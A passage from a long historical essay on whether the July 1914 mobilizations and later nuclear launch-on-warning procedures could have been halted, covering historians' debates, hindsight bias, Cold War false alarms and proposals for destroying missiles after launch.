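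Russia also failed to keep the mobilization secret. Luigi Albertini, another historian of the crisis, concluded that Sazonov had expected to mobilize without Germany finding out at once, and had not realized that the army would post the call-up in public. 1914-1918-online lists Sazonov's misunderstanding of the mobilization plans among Albertini's main criticisms of him. On the morning of 31 July, the German ambassador brought one of the red call-up posters to the Russian foreign ministry. Berlin had reliable confirmation of the mobilization by 11:45 that morning and ordered its own preliminary measures at 1 p.m., about nineteen hours after the Russian order.

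Van Evera calculates from such delays that a state could gain at most two to four days by mobilizing first. This advantage was small for a step so likely to provoke the other side, but many leaders in 1914 believed that a delay of even one to three days could affect the outcome of the war.

Even a well-prepared partial mobilization might not have prevented war. On 29 July Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign secretary, warned the Russians that Germany would have to mobilize if they mobilized against Austria alone. Leopold Berchtold, the Austrian foreign minister, thought the partial mobilization required Austria-Hungary and Germany to mobilize fully. Van Evera finds that Germany apparently decided to attack when it learned of the partial mobilization, before it heard of the general one. He concludes that writers have exaggerated how far inflexible Russian plans caused the war. The general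 order still mattered because it threatened Germany directly and, unlike the partial one, called up Russian troops on the German border.

### Dobrorolski's later account

Dobrorolski later wrote that after the government's decisions of 24 July "the war was already a decided thing," and that the telegrams between Russia and Germany were only "the staging for an historical drama." Trachtenberg, who quotes the passage, thinks it is probably too extreme.

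The claim that the matter was settled on 24 July fits badly with what Dobrorolski himself saw. On 29 July a telegram led Tsar Nicholas to cancel the general mobilization, and Dobrorolski was holding the order when the call came. If the matter had already been settled, Yanushkevich would not have needed to spend 30 July persuading Sazonov, who then had to persuade Nicholas.

His view has some support. The preparatory measures stayed in force through the cancellation and the partial order, and they made a general mobilization quicker and more tempting. Wilhelm's telegram delayed it by less than a day. Žukas reports Christopher Clark's view that the telegrams could delay decisions but not alter the two powers' strategic positions. But the delay depended on one man's decision, which is hard to reconcile with an outcome already decided. Dobrorolski may also have found it comfortable to date the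 decision to 24 July, before his own section had pressed for the general order.

### Could Russia have stopped?

The first general order was stopped before it went out. Wilhelm's telegram left Berlin at half past six, and Dobrorolski received the call to halt at about half past nine. Reading the telegram, deciding, sending word and halting the order therefore took about three hours by the local clocks.

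The second order is harder to judge because nobody tried to stop it. The German ultimatum gave Russia twelve hours to answer. The mobilization order had gone from the telegraph office to posters in the capital in a single night, and a countermand could have gone out over the same wires. Bringing the reservists home and restoring the timetable would have taken much longer, but that did not make stopping impossible. Russia had also done nothing irreversible yet. Its troops were still on its own soil, and the war with Germany began with a German declaration that evening.

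Nicholas had the authority to halt both orders. He also knew the main danger, because he had resisted general mobilization for fear of provoking Germany. Like Wilhelm, he had to rely on soldiers who opposed a halt to tell him how it would affect the army. They feared that a half-mobilized Russia might face Germany and Austria-Hungary together. In 1912 the Austrian army had mobilized in Galicia without Russian intelligence noticing, so few officers in St. Petersburg were confident they would spot an attack in time.

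Russia had not prepared a partial mobilization that it could later extend, and by late July it was too late to create one. But its leaders chose the general mobilization on 30 July and chose not to reverse it on 31 July, although Nicholas said that stopping it was technically impossible.

Russia's leaders might have chosen differently if Austria had been stopping too. Under one proposal still being discussed on 31 July, the Austrian army would halt at Belgrade and Austria would negotiate with Russia through German mediation, while Russia suspended all its military preparations. News of Russia's general mobilization reached Vienna that day, and Emperor Franz Joseph telegraphed Kaiser Wilhelm that he saw no more room for diplomacy.

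## How historians came to dispute the war by timetable

On 30 July 1914 Bethmann Hollweg told a meeting of Prussian ministers that Europe's governments had lost control and the stone had started to roll. News of Russia's general mobilization had not yet reached Berlin, and he was still trying to influence events. At three o'clock that morning he had demanded that Austria accept a negotiated solution, as Trachtenberg recounts in the debate that Jervis and colleagues published. Yet the idea that nobody could stop the war became, in various forms, its most popular explanation. Historians have disputed that explanation for decades, though parts of it have survived.

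### Leaders who said nobody had steered

The governments began arguing over blame at once, each accusing its enemies of choosing war. Britain published a Blue Book of selected diplomatic papers the day after it entered the war, and Russian, Belgian, French and Austrian volumes followed within a year, according to an essay published by CIRSD, a research center in Belgrade.

The idea that nobody had chosen the war arose mostly after it. David Lloyd George, who sat in the cabinet that took Britain into the war and became prime minister during it, said in December 1920 that no leader had "quite meant war" and that they had "glided, or rather staggered and stumbled" into it. In his memoirs of the 1930s, he wrote that the nations "slithered over the brink." Herwig (2011) quotes and attacks both remarks in *Military Doomsday Machine*.

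German officials had a stronger motive to spread the blame. Article 231 of the Treaty of Versailles made Germany and its allies responsible for the damage the war had caused. The American delegation had added it to give reparations a legal basis, but the German foreign minister denounced it as a "war guilt clause." According to 1914-1918-online, the German Foreign Office set up a section to fight the clause, paid for journals and lecture tours, and published more than forty volumes of documents. The editors left out some of Kaiser Wilhelm's more revealing marginal notes and falsified other documents.

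Jarausch (2012) reports in *The Illusion of Limited War* that in 1918 Bethmann thought the war too colossal a catastrophe to have a single cause, but admitted that he had followed a policy of the utmost risk. Someone who knowingly takes a risk has made a decision, even if they did not want the result.

Some interwar historians rejected the story of shared misfortune. The French historian Pierre Renouvin held the German and Austrian leaders primarily responsible. Albertini's study, published during the Second World War, made the timetable central to its explanation but still assigned the "final, definite responsibility" to the German military planners, because their mobilization plans made war certain.

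### Tuchman, Taylor and Schelling

In *The Guns of August*, Tuchman turned the argument about plans into a story of helpless leaders. She wrote that the heads of state tried to back away from the brink but "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward." The book appeared in 1962, months before the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy had read it, and during the crisis he told his brother Robert that he would not follow a course that would let someone write a comparable book called *The Missiles of October*. The National Interest's *The Great War*, an essay on how historians have explained the war, calls her reading mistaken but of considerable value in that crisis. Kennedy took from her book a reason to give both sides time to think, which was sensible whether or not she was right about 1914.

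The British historian A. J. P. Taylor gave the theory its name in *War by Time-Table* (1969). He argued that every general staff had built its plans around railways and believed that it could not improvise new ones. Leaders made threats that had worked in earlier crises, and this time the threats set off the plans. Taylor thought that only the German plan turned mobilization directly into an invasion. But he denied that German leaders deliberately aimed to conquer Europe, and thought that events moved too fast for anyone to form such an aim.

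Taylor had explained the war differently before. In 1945 he argued that German elites saw war as a way out of their troubles at home, and in *The Struggle for Mastery in Europe* (1954) he blamed the incompetence of Wilhelm and Bethmann and the ambitions of the German generals. By 1969 his explanation had changed much more than the documents had. He was now writing for readers who lived with nuclear missiles and had an obvious reason to care about a war that started because each side relied on threats.

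In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, used the mobilizations of 1914 to explain why reasonable people might hurry into a war they did not want. If moving first gives an advantage, each government has to worry about being second, and about the other government acting on the same fear. Precautions then look like preparations for attack, and each round of them makes the next more urgent.

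A simplified version with invented numbers shows how much depends on the cost of being late. Suppose a government values peace at 100, a war in which it moves first at 60, and a war in which its enemy moves first at 0. Let *p* be the probability that the enemy is about to move. Waiting is then worth 100 × (1 − *p*), so moving first becomes the better choice once *p* passes 40 percent. If the government could absorb the first blow more easily, and valued moving second at 40, it could afford to wait until *p* reached about 67 percent. In general, it moves first when

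*p* > (peace − moving first) ÷ (peace − moving second).

In this model the leaders choose at every step, but if delay would do them great harm, they choose war on weak evidence. The model also assumes that they prefer peace to a war they start themselves. If they prefer moving first to peace, the right-hand side is negative and they attack however safe they feel. Much of the later dispute is about whether this was true of Germany.

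### The case that leaders knew and chose

Fritz Fischer, a historian at the University of Hamburg, argued that Germany's leaders chose war. *Griff nach der Weltmacht* (1961), published in English as *Germany's Aims in the First World War*, and its sequel *Krieg der Illusionen* (1969) described a German elite that feared decline abroad and reform at home and saw war as an answer to both. Fischer traced the plan for war to a meeting between Kaiser Wilhelm II and his military chiefs in December 1912. That claim has lost support, and historians still dispute what the meeting decided.

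According to Fischer, in the last days of July Bethmann and the Foreign Office held back German mobilization until Russia had mobilized, accepting some military disadvantage so that the German public would see the war as defensive and Britain might stay out. President Raymond Poincaré likewise kept French troops ten kilometres behind the border so that no stray clash could make France look like the aggressor. Governments that had no choice but to follow their mobilization schedules could not have given up days or ground for the sake of appearances.

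Trachtenberg rejected much of Fischer's case against Germany but agreed that the leaders had not lost control. In *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990/91), he argued against the view, made influential by Albertini, that civilians stumbled into war because they did not understand what mobilization involved. Governments had discussed this for decades. In 1892, while France and Russia were negotiating their alliance, a French general told Tsar Alexander III that to mobilize was to declare war, and the Tsar replied that he understood it the same way. On Trachtenberg's reading, Sazonov knew on 30 July 1914 that general mobilization would very probably bring war, and he asked for mobilization because he thought war was coming anyway.

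That answers the charge of ignorance better than the charge of haste. Sazonov may have understood mobilization perfectly well and still have felt he had no time to test his belief that war was certain. Trachtenberg's 2017 essay allows for this. He complains that talk of military schedules lets political leaders "off the hook," but accepts as largely correct the claim that Russia's general mobilization cut short a political process that might have ended in agreement. On 31 July Grey was ready to tell France and Russia that Britain would have nothing more to do with the consequences if they refused a reasonable German proposal. By the time he drafted the telegram saying so, Berlin had probably already heard about Russia's mobilization order.

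He adds, however, that the negotiations had become serious only because armies were preparing to fight. Bethmann had assumed for weeks that Russia was bluffing, and changed course after learning of its partial mobilization. One therefore can't assume that the diplomacy would have continued without the military measures.

The political scientist Jack Levy tried to separate what leaders wanted from what their situation allowed. His article *Preferences, Constraints, and Choices in July 1914* (1990/91) compared how each government ranked four outcomes: a negotiated peace, a local war between Austria and Serbia, a continental war, and a world war that included Britain. More than a decade later, he wrote that war was already likely at the time of the assassination, and that leaders had "some room to maneuver, but not much," which shrank as the crisis went on. This is closer to the timetable theory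 than Trachtenberg's position is, although Levy's constraints were mainly alliances, the balance of power and domestic politics.

How governments ranked the possible outcomes matters a great deal. Dale Copeland, replying to Trachtenberg in 2017, argued that Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia because it wanted to fight before Russia grew too strong. If so, he said, the exact order of the German and Russian mobilizations is a distraction. Stephen Schuker, the other respondent, reached a similar conclusion and added that in France and Russia, mostly soldiers talked of preventive war, and they had little power.

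David Stevenson's *War by Timetable? The Railway Race before 1914* (1999) still treated the railways as a cause of the war, but a slower one. For years each general staff had lobbied for extra track, longer platforms and more lines to the frontier. Russia, borrowing from France, planned new lines that would bring its army to the German border days sooner by about 1917. German planners could see their lead over Russia disappearing. In terms of the rule above, the railway programs made future peace look less valuable to Germany, so a war in 1914 looked better by comparison. The programs created a motive for war, but statesmen still had to decide to act on it.

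Keir Lieber went furthest, in *The New History of World War I* (2007). He concluded that German leaders provoked the war to dominate the continent, expected it to be long and bloody, and neither lost control of events nor attacked for fear that their enemies would move first. Some contemporary reports are hard to reconcile with the claim that they expected a long war. During the crisis, the Bavarian ambassador in Berlin wrote that the General Staff expected to defeat France within four weeks. Lieber also drew on a contested reinterpretation of the Schlieffen Plan. His claim that German leaders had not lost control is better supported, since the documents show them discussing what to do and disagreeing about it.

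Another objection applies to every theory that blames the machinery. Levy and Vasquez, in *The Outbreak of the First World War*, ask why conditions that had existed for years produced a war in 1914 and not in the crises of 1905, 1908–09, 1911 or 1912–13. The armies had railway timetables in all of those crises, so having the plans did not by itself make war unavoidable. The earlier crises are weaker evidence about what happens after a general mobilization has begun, because no great power ordered one in them. Russia and Austria reinforced their armies in the winter of 1912–13 and then stood down, so smaller measures, at least, were reversible.

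Herwig makes a related point about countries with no urgent timetable. Italy, an ally of Germany and Austria, decided that their treaty did not oblige it to fight and stayed neutral until it joined the other side in 1915. In Britain, Grey led a determined minority of ministers who had to win over a reluctant cabinet majority. Neither government was rushing reservists to its frontier, yet both entered the war.

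### A belief in attack

In 1984, Van Evera and Jack Snyder offered the best defense of what remained of the older view. They agreed that people made the decisions, but thought those people shared a mistaken belief that made delay look disastrous. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had all strengthened the defender, yet European officers taught that wars would be short and that the attacker would win. Van Evera called these ideas the cult of the offensive.

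One of his examples is a calculation by Ferdinand Foch, later the supreme Allied commander. If two thousand attackers face one thousand defenders and every man fires once a minute, the attackers fire one thousand more bullets a minute than the defenders. With rifles that fire ten times a minute, they fire ten thousand more. Foch concluded that better firearms favored the attack, but he left out that the attackers would be running across open ground while the defenders lay in trenches.

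Such beliefs made delay look more dangerous. Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, told the cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. Van Evera argues that the incentive to move first depends on how secretly a side can mobilize, how far a head start changes the balance of forces, and how much ground that change lets it take or hold. If leaders had understood how strong the defense was, losing a day would have looked much less frightening, even with the same trains.

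Snyder's *The Ideology of the Offensive* (1984) explained why armies held on to the idea. Offensive plans let a general staff set the course of a war instead of reacting to the enemy, and they justified large budgets and freedom from civilian interference. The General Staff's single plan for 1914 fits this explanation well.

Scott Sagan replied in *1914 Revisited* (1986) that the armies had sounder reasons to attack. A power that stayed on the defensive could not rescue an ally. France needed Russia to invade Germany quickly, or Germany could send nearly all its forces against France, and Austria depended on Germany to draw off the Russians. On this view, the pressure to hurry came from political commitments, and better lessons from earlier wars would not have removed it. Sagan's point explains Russia's promise of an early offensive better than Van Evera's does, but it doesn't explain Foch's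 arithmetic. The two causes probably reinforced each other, since a general who has promised to attack has a motive to believe that attacks succeed.

Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) described the crisis as "saturated with agency," full of people making choices whose combined effect they did not foresee, although its title suggests a return to Lloyd George. Clark spread responsibility across several capitals and criticized Russia's early military measures in particular. Snyder returned to the subject in 2014, asking how all the rival powers could have thought 1914 was a better year for war than a later one, when if one side's military prospects are improving, its rival's should be getting worse. In *Everyone's Favorite Year for War—or Not?* (Snyder and Levy 2015), Levy questioned whether they had all thought so.

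### What would settle it

Few specialists now think that railway schedules forced unwilling governments to fight. Most accept that small groups made the decisions, that the German plan left unusually little time between mobilizing and attacking, and that military preparations shortened the time for diplomacy. They still disagree about what the German leaders wanted. According to MIT OpenCourseWare course notes, even those who put most of the blame on Germany disagree about whether its leaders started the war deliberately or took a reckless gamble.

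Better evidence about Bethmann's intentions on 30 July would help most. If he would have accepted a settlement that left Serbia punished but independent, he preferred peace to a continental war, and the haste of the next two days mattered a great deal. If he sent his telegrams to Vienna only to look good later, the haste mattered much less. His aide Kurt Riezler kept a diary, but its entries for July 1914 survive on loose sheets, and some historians suspect that Riezler rewrote them after the war. For Russia, a contemporary record of how Sazonov expected Germany to respond to a general mobilization would be better evidence than anything he wrote in exile.

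The claim about trains needs a different kind of evidence, such as staff calculations from before August 1914 of how much disruption halting or redirecting a deployment would cause. Much of the German material was lost in 1945, so the brief halt Wilhelm ordered at the Luxembourg border is one of the few practical tests.

### What knowing the outcome does to judgment

Records made at the time deserve this preference even when the later witness is honest. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested how knowing an outcome changes people's sense of how likely it had been. Students read a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as the 1814 fighting between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read no ending. Each of the other four groups read a different ending, presented as what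 had really happened, and was told to base its estimates on the rest of the passage. The average probabilities for the Gurkha war were as follows.

| Outcome | Group told no outcome | Group told this outcome had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

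Every ending looked more likely to the people who thought it was true, including the endings Fischhoff had made up. The average rise across the study's four events was about 11 percentage points. The students also changed their minds about which facts in the passage mattered and picked out those that fitted the ending they had read.

Telling people to ignore the outcome did not correct this. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know the ending, and in a third, to predict the answers of other students who did not know it. Both groups still gave the reported ending too high a probability. Fischhoff called the effect creeping determinism. Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, he and Ruth Beyth also asked students to estimate the chances of various events, and later asked them to recall their estimates. The students tended to remember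 giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened.

These results give a reason to distrust memoirs even when their writers were sincere. When Dobrorolski wrote that the war was already decided on 24 July, he may have been sincerely reporting how July 1914 looked to him years later. The same may be partly true of Lloyd George's claim that the nations slithered into war. Memory as well as self-interest can lead a writer to describe the war as inevitable, and a reader usually cannot tell which did.

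But the experiments do not show that any particular memoir is wrong. An outcome can look inevitable afterwards because it was close to inevitable, and an average shift of 11 points is too small to turn an open question into a certainty. Fischhoff's students were judging strangers' affairs from a few lines of text. Unlike memoirists, they had no careers to defend and no years in which to revise their story. Creeping determinism also cannot explain Bethmann's remark about the rolling stone, because he made it before the war began. He may have been despairing, or preparing an excuse.

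Historians who emphasize choice also know that the crisis ended in war. If knowing an outcome changes which facts seem relevant, a historian who knows that Germany invaded Belgium may see plans for war in remarks they would have dismissed as bluster if the crisis had ended peacefully. The remarks made at the disputed meeting of December 1912 are an obvious candidate for such a reading.

### Railways and cyber weapons

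The old version of the story remains popular as a warning about new technology. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, gave a speech in 1976 describing nation after nation sliding into a war it could not get out of, and in his book *Diplomacy* (1994) he called the arrangements of 1914 a "doomsday machine." Francis Gavin made a more careful comparison in *Crisis Instability and Preemption* (2017), where he asked what the railways of 1914 could teach about cyber capabilities, the tools states use to spy on, disrupt or damage one another's computer systems.

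Gavin found four similarities between railways and cyber technology. Both help an army most when combined with other forces, since neither a train nor a computer virus can occupy a country. Both grew out of civilian life, and their civilian and military uses are hard to separate. Both tied societies more closely together, though such ties did not prevent war in 1914. Both also speed up events, so leaders must decide faster than their institutions are used to.

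The differences are at least as important. Anyone could see a railway and count its trains, and once troops were moving it was clear whose they were and where they were going. A state can build cyber weapons in secret, change them quickly and hide where an attack came from. Russia's call-up posters proved that it was mobilizing, but a cyber attack may not leave such clear evidence. A government that can't tell whether its rival has mobilized has to guess at *p*.

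Gavin concludes, "Railways did not cause World War I." He blames political rivalries and advises studying them before asking what a technology makes more likely. But he overstates how widely Germany's war plans were known when he calls them an open secret. The broad idea of attacking France first was an open secret, but the General Staff had hidden the planned raid on Liège from most of its own government.

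That secrecy fits Gavin's main lesson, which is about institutions. By 1914 armies could move much faster than before, but governments had hardly improved how they shared and weighed information. Rivals had no regular place to explain their actions, allies kept their plans from each other, and civilians and soldiers within the same government often did too. Gavin suggests that something like the United Nations, NATO or a national security council might have kept the crisis from becoming a general war, even without resolving the underlying quarrels.

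## Nuclear missiles and launch on warning

Within half an hour of entering Luxembourg too early on 1 August 1914, German soldiers received an order to leave. A nuclear missile fired from Russia can reach the United States in about the same time, and nobody can recall it, so any decision to stop must come before launch. Launch on warning means firing missiles on evidence of an incoming attack, before the attack lands. A government that keeps this option open may have only minutes to find out whether the evidence is false.

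### Why nobody can call a missile back

A bomber has a crew, a radio and fuel for hours of flight, so commanders can launch it early and recall it later. A ballistic missile fires its main engines for only the first few minutes. Its warheads then coast through space toward the target, and nothing on board can turn them back.

A nuclear missile cannot be called back after launch, but it could be destroyed in flight. Test missiles carry a device that lets a safety officer blow them up if they stray off course. In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, the physicist Sherman Frankel (1990) pointed out that missiles carrying nuclear warheads had no such device.

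The American chain of command has few places to stop an order either. Blair (2020) wrote in *Loose Cannons* that its designers meant it to enable a quick launch, not to block one. Once the president chooses a prepared strike option, the Pentagon war room turns the choice into an order with authentication and unlock codes and sends it directly to the crews of the submarines, bombers and land-based missiles. Other headquarters receive the order at the same time, so the crews do not wait for their approval.

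### From detection to impact

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators. Radars built in the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes' warning of such an attack. Satellites that detect the heat of missile engines later raised this to 25 to 30 minutes, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary. An early radar network gave only three to seven minutes' warning of missiles fired from submarines near the American coast.

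A president gets only part of the 30 minutes. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) estimated that military staff have three or four minutes to judge whether a warning is genuine. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, estimated that the president would then have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. By these estimates, the two steps take six to eleven minutes in total. The rest goes to detecting the launch, reaching the president, sending the order and firing the missiles before the first warheads land.

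An alarm on 3 October 1979 showed how little time a submarine attack would leave. At four in the morning, the Pentagon added William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, to a conference call. One of three West Coast radars had reported, with high confidence, a submarine missile heading for the sea off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) wrote that he wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes." The duty officer decided against escalating because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit. The passing of the predicted impact time was good evidence of a false alarm, but anyone who had to decide before impact could not have waited for it.

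### Three false alarms

The American system looked for two independent signs of a missile, the heat of its engine and its echo on radar. When the data looked odd, officers at four command posts discussed them in a conference call. The posts were the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, which assessed the warnings; Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the Pentagon's command center; and its backup in Maryland. Between January 1979 and June 1980, Hart and Goldwater counted 147 calls about possible threats to North America, or about two a week. Four went on to a second stage with more senior officers, and none reached the third, which would have brought in the president.

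One of those four began shortly before nine in the morning on 9 November 1979, according to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. A simulated Soviet attack, which staff were using to test software, got into the live warning system. Screens showed 1,400 missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive. At least ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

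Harold Brown, the defense secretary, explained the episode to Carter in a report attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon received some data directly from the sensors as well as through NORAD, and officers there noticed contradictions within a minute. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no attack. Brown wrote that officers reached a firm conclusion in less than six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight. Either time was short enough for officers to reach a conclusion before land-based missiles would have arrived, but NORAD's screen also showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way. If those had been real and fired from close to shore, some could have landed before the officers reached their conclusion.

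Brown also assured Carter that no American nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. But Forden writes that the underground launch crews of Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning, and Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown's report ended with reassuring points to make to Congress and the press, so he had a reason to describe the response narrowly. He was also too confident about the remedy, telling Carter that a new rule on connecting the test computer had eliminated the possibility of a repeat. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that test data passed as real on two consecutive days the following March, once because of a software error and once because an operator in Australia set a switch wrongly. Staff caught both errors immediately. GAO, Congress's auditor, reports in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981)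 that the Air Force eventually spent $16 million on a separate test center.

The next serious alarm came from a faulty chip. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts test messages to check that the lines worked. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the chip began replacing some zeros with twos. Strategic Air Command's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, many more. The duty controller telephoned NORAD, whose own screen showed no missiles because it got its data by another route.

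In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that within two minutes bomber crews were under orders to go to their aircraft and start the engines. After twelve minutes the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 that had supposedly already landed. Officers doubted the data almost from the start because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern and different posts saw different numbers. Ending the whole alert still took 33 minutes, longer than a real missile would have needed to arrive. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because its crew was still following the procedure for a threat conference.

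The fault returned on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and bomber crews started their engines again. Engineers then changed the format of the test message. Strategic Air Command also told its duty officer that, under most conditions, NORAD's warning had to be compared with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

A well-known story probably dates from the first of these June nights. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places this in November 1979, but Kimball's date of 3 June 1980 fits the time of the call much better. If Gates remembered it correctly, the false report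 nearly reached the president even though duty officers already doubted it.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had evaluated the data correctly at every step. But the GAO testified in 1985 that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions." The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that officers might have reacted more strongly if relations with Moscow had been worse that week, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time. One side's precautions could also have alarmed the other, as in 1914. When reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and respond with their own, a Pentagon official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

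The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 depended much more on one man. Shortly after midnight in Moscow, sunlight reflected off high clouds above the American missile fields, and a new satellite system reported a missile launch, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the monitoring bunker, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He took about five minutes to decide that the alarm was false. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted the new satellites. Ground radar showed nothing, but Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes that radar would not have picked up real missiles until minutes later. The lack of a radar signal may therefore have been weak evidence when Petrov decided.

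In each of these cases people rejected the machine's warning, which is evidence against a simple account of automation bias. In the American alarms they could check the warning against a separate source, while Petrov mostly had to judge whether the reported attack made sense. His test would have helped little in November 1979, when the screens showed a realistic mass attack. Forden suggests that a Soviet warning of hundreds of missiles might have led to a launch.

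### Where the deadline comes from

The half-hour flight is a physical limit, but the need to decide within it comes from policy. Missile silos are in known places, so a president who wants to use the missiles inside has to launch before an attack destroys them. A president prepared to lose them can wait, because submarines at sea are very hard to find and can retaliate later. Under this policy, called riding out an attack, the president learns that an alarm was false when no warheads arrive.

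Supporters of launch on warning argue that it deters an attack on the silos, because an enemy who expects them to be empty has less reason to strike. They can also cite Hart and Goldwater's warning that missiles from enemy submarines could destroy many of the sensors and command posts early in an attack. A president who waited might still have submarines but struggle to send them orders. This is a serious objection to relying on submarines alone, but it is also a reason to build communications that can survive an attack and to get command planes into the air, which does no harm if the alarm is false.

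Frankel doubted that launch on warning would deter an enemy, because the time for a decision is so short that the enemy may not believe any leader would use the option. Odom objected that explosions from the first American salvo could destroy the American missiles that followed it, according to the National Security Archive (2019). He advised dropping the option, but his superiors disregarded the advice. As a presidential candidate, George W. Bush called the ability to launch within minutes an "unnecessary vestige of cold-war confrontation," in a speech quoted by the National Security Archive, but the United States kept that ability.

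Defenders of land-based missiles, such as Huessy in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, cite Senators Hart and Goldwater to dispute the claim that false warnings nearly caused a war. The senators' evidence shows that the checks worked in June 1980. But it comes from peacetime, and the officers who made the checks did not have to decide whether to launch. With submarines at sea, the United States accepts the deadline mainly to keep its 400 silos useful.

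### Destroying a missile after launch

Frankel proposed moving the point of no return to later in the flight. His "destructive action link" would let a control center send a coded signal through satellites to destroy the warheads in space. He calculated that a satellite would need only about 12 watts of transmitting power. A 32-bit code has some 4.3 billion possible values, so an enemy with 100 guesses would have about one chance in 43 million of finding it. To guard against spies stealing the codes, he added a second signal that would permanently switch off the link once a president had irrevocably decided to attack.

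Disarming the warhead would have been simpler, but the country under threat would still see it coming and might retaliate. Frankel therefore suggested setting off a very small nuclear explosion high above the earth, which that country's X-ray detectors could confirm. He thought the United States and the Soviet Union had already accepted such a duty in a 1971 agreement, in which each promised to make every effort to destroy or render harmless a weapon it launched by accident.

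The US Air Force had rejected the idea long before. According to the writer Eric Schlosser, quoted in Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, Strategic Air Command feared that the Soviets might find a way to blow up all its missiles in flight. Retired submarine commanders told Frankel they disliked the added complexity and possible unreliability. He found no government study of the idea in archives or by asking former officials, so the military seems to have refused it without much analysis.

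Frankel's switch-off signal partly addresses the fear of sabotage, though it would have to work in wartime. A harder problem arises when both countries are ready to launch on warning. Frankel thought his link would give leaders about 20 more minutes to check an alarm after firing. But the other side would see the missiles within a minute or two and start its own countdown, as Germany did when Russia mobilized. An American president might destroy the missiles after 15 minutes and find that Soviet ones were already on their way. The link protects better against a single accidental launch than against a mistaken order to fire hundreds of missiles. Frankel also acknowledged that it might tempt a leader to launch missiles as a bluff, although he thought this unlikely.

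### Perimeter and its crew

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in the 1980s because its leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could respond. The National Security Archive's 2012 account describes it as semi-automatic. If certain conditions held, such as nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and no contact with the leadership, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

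On this account people still took the last step, so Perimeter could not start a war by itself. But the officers would have had no superior to consult and perhaps no way to check the system's information. Blair was uneasy that launch orders depended on so few people and so much automation. In principle Perimeter could have made a hasty launch less likely, because leaders who trusted it to retaliate after their deaths had less need to fire on warning. The system may still have been operating in the early 1990s, but its later history remains secret.

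### AI and the authority to launch

On 16 November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and, according to the White House, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. In December 2024 Congress wrote the principle into American policy in section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025, under which AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. The United States and Russia were among the states that voted against it.

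The Lima statement is not a treaty and provides for no inspections, and section 1638 sets no penalty. Both focus on the decision and its execution. People were already in charge of those in 1979, 1980 and 1983, when the danger came from false information and too little time. Researchers have had AI models play leaders in simulated nuclear crises, but a government could keep all of these promises and still use AI to sort its warning data. That might save a few useful minutes, but it could also remove a check if officers saw only the AI's conclusion instead of the separate satellite and radar readings.

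### Before and after launch

After a launch, crews *could not stop* the missile, partly because Strategic Air Command had refused to install a destruct link years before any of these alarms. The answer to question 1 would change only if armed missiles carried one.

Before launch, the answer to question 2 depends on where the missiles come from. Six to eight minutes of checking fits within a half-hour flight, but no reorganization could make it fit reliably within three to seven minutes of warning. A government that insists on firing before missiles from nearby submarines land may therefore be unable to stop a mistake. It has chosen to accept that risk, because it could instead wait and rely on its own submarines.

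The officers who could see the raw data had no power to order a launch, and the president, who had that power, would have depended on their summary. In the American alarms, this division worked as a safeguard because officers determined that the alarms were false before they reached Carter. Petrov could stop the process only by declining to report the alarm as real.

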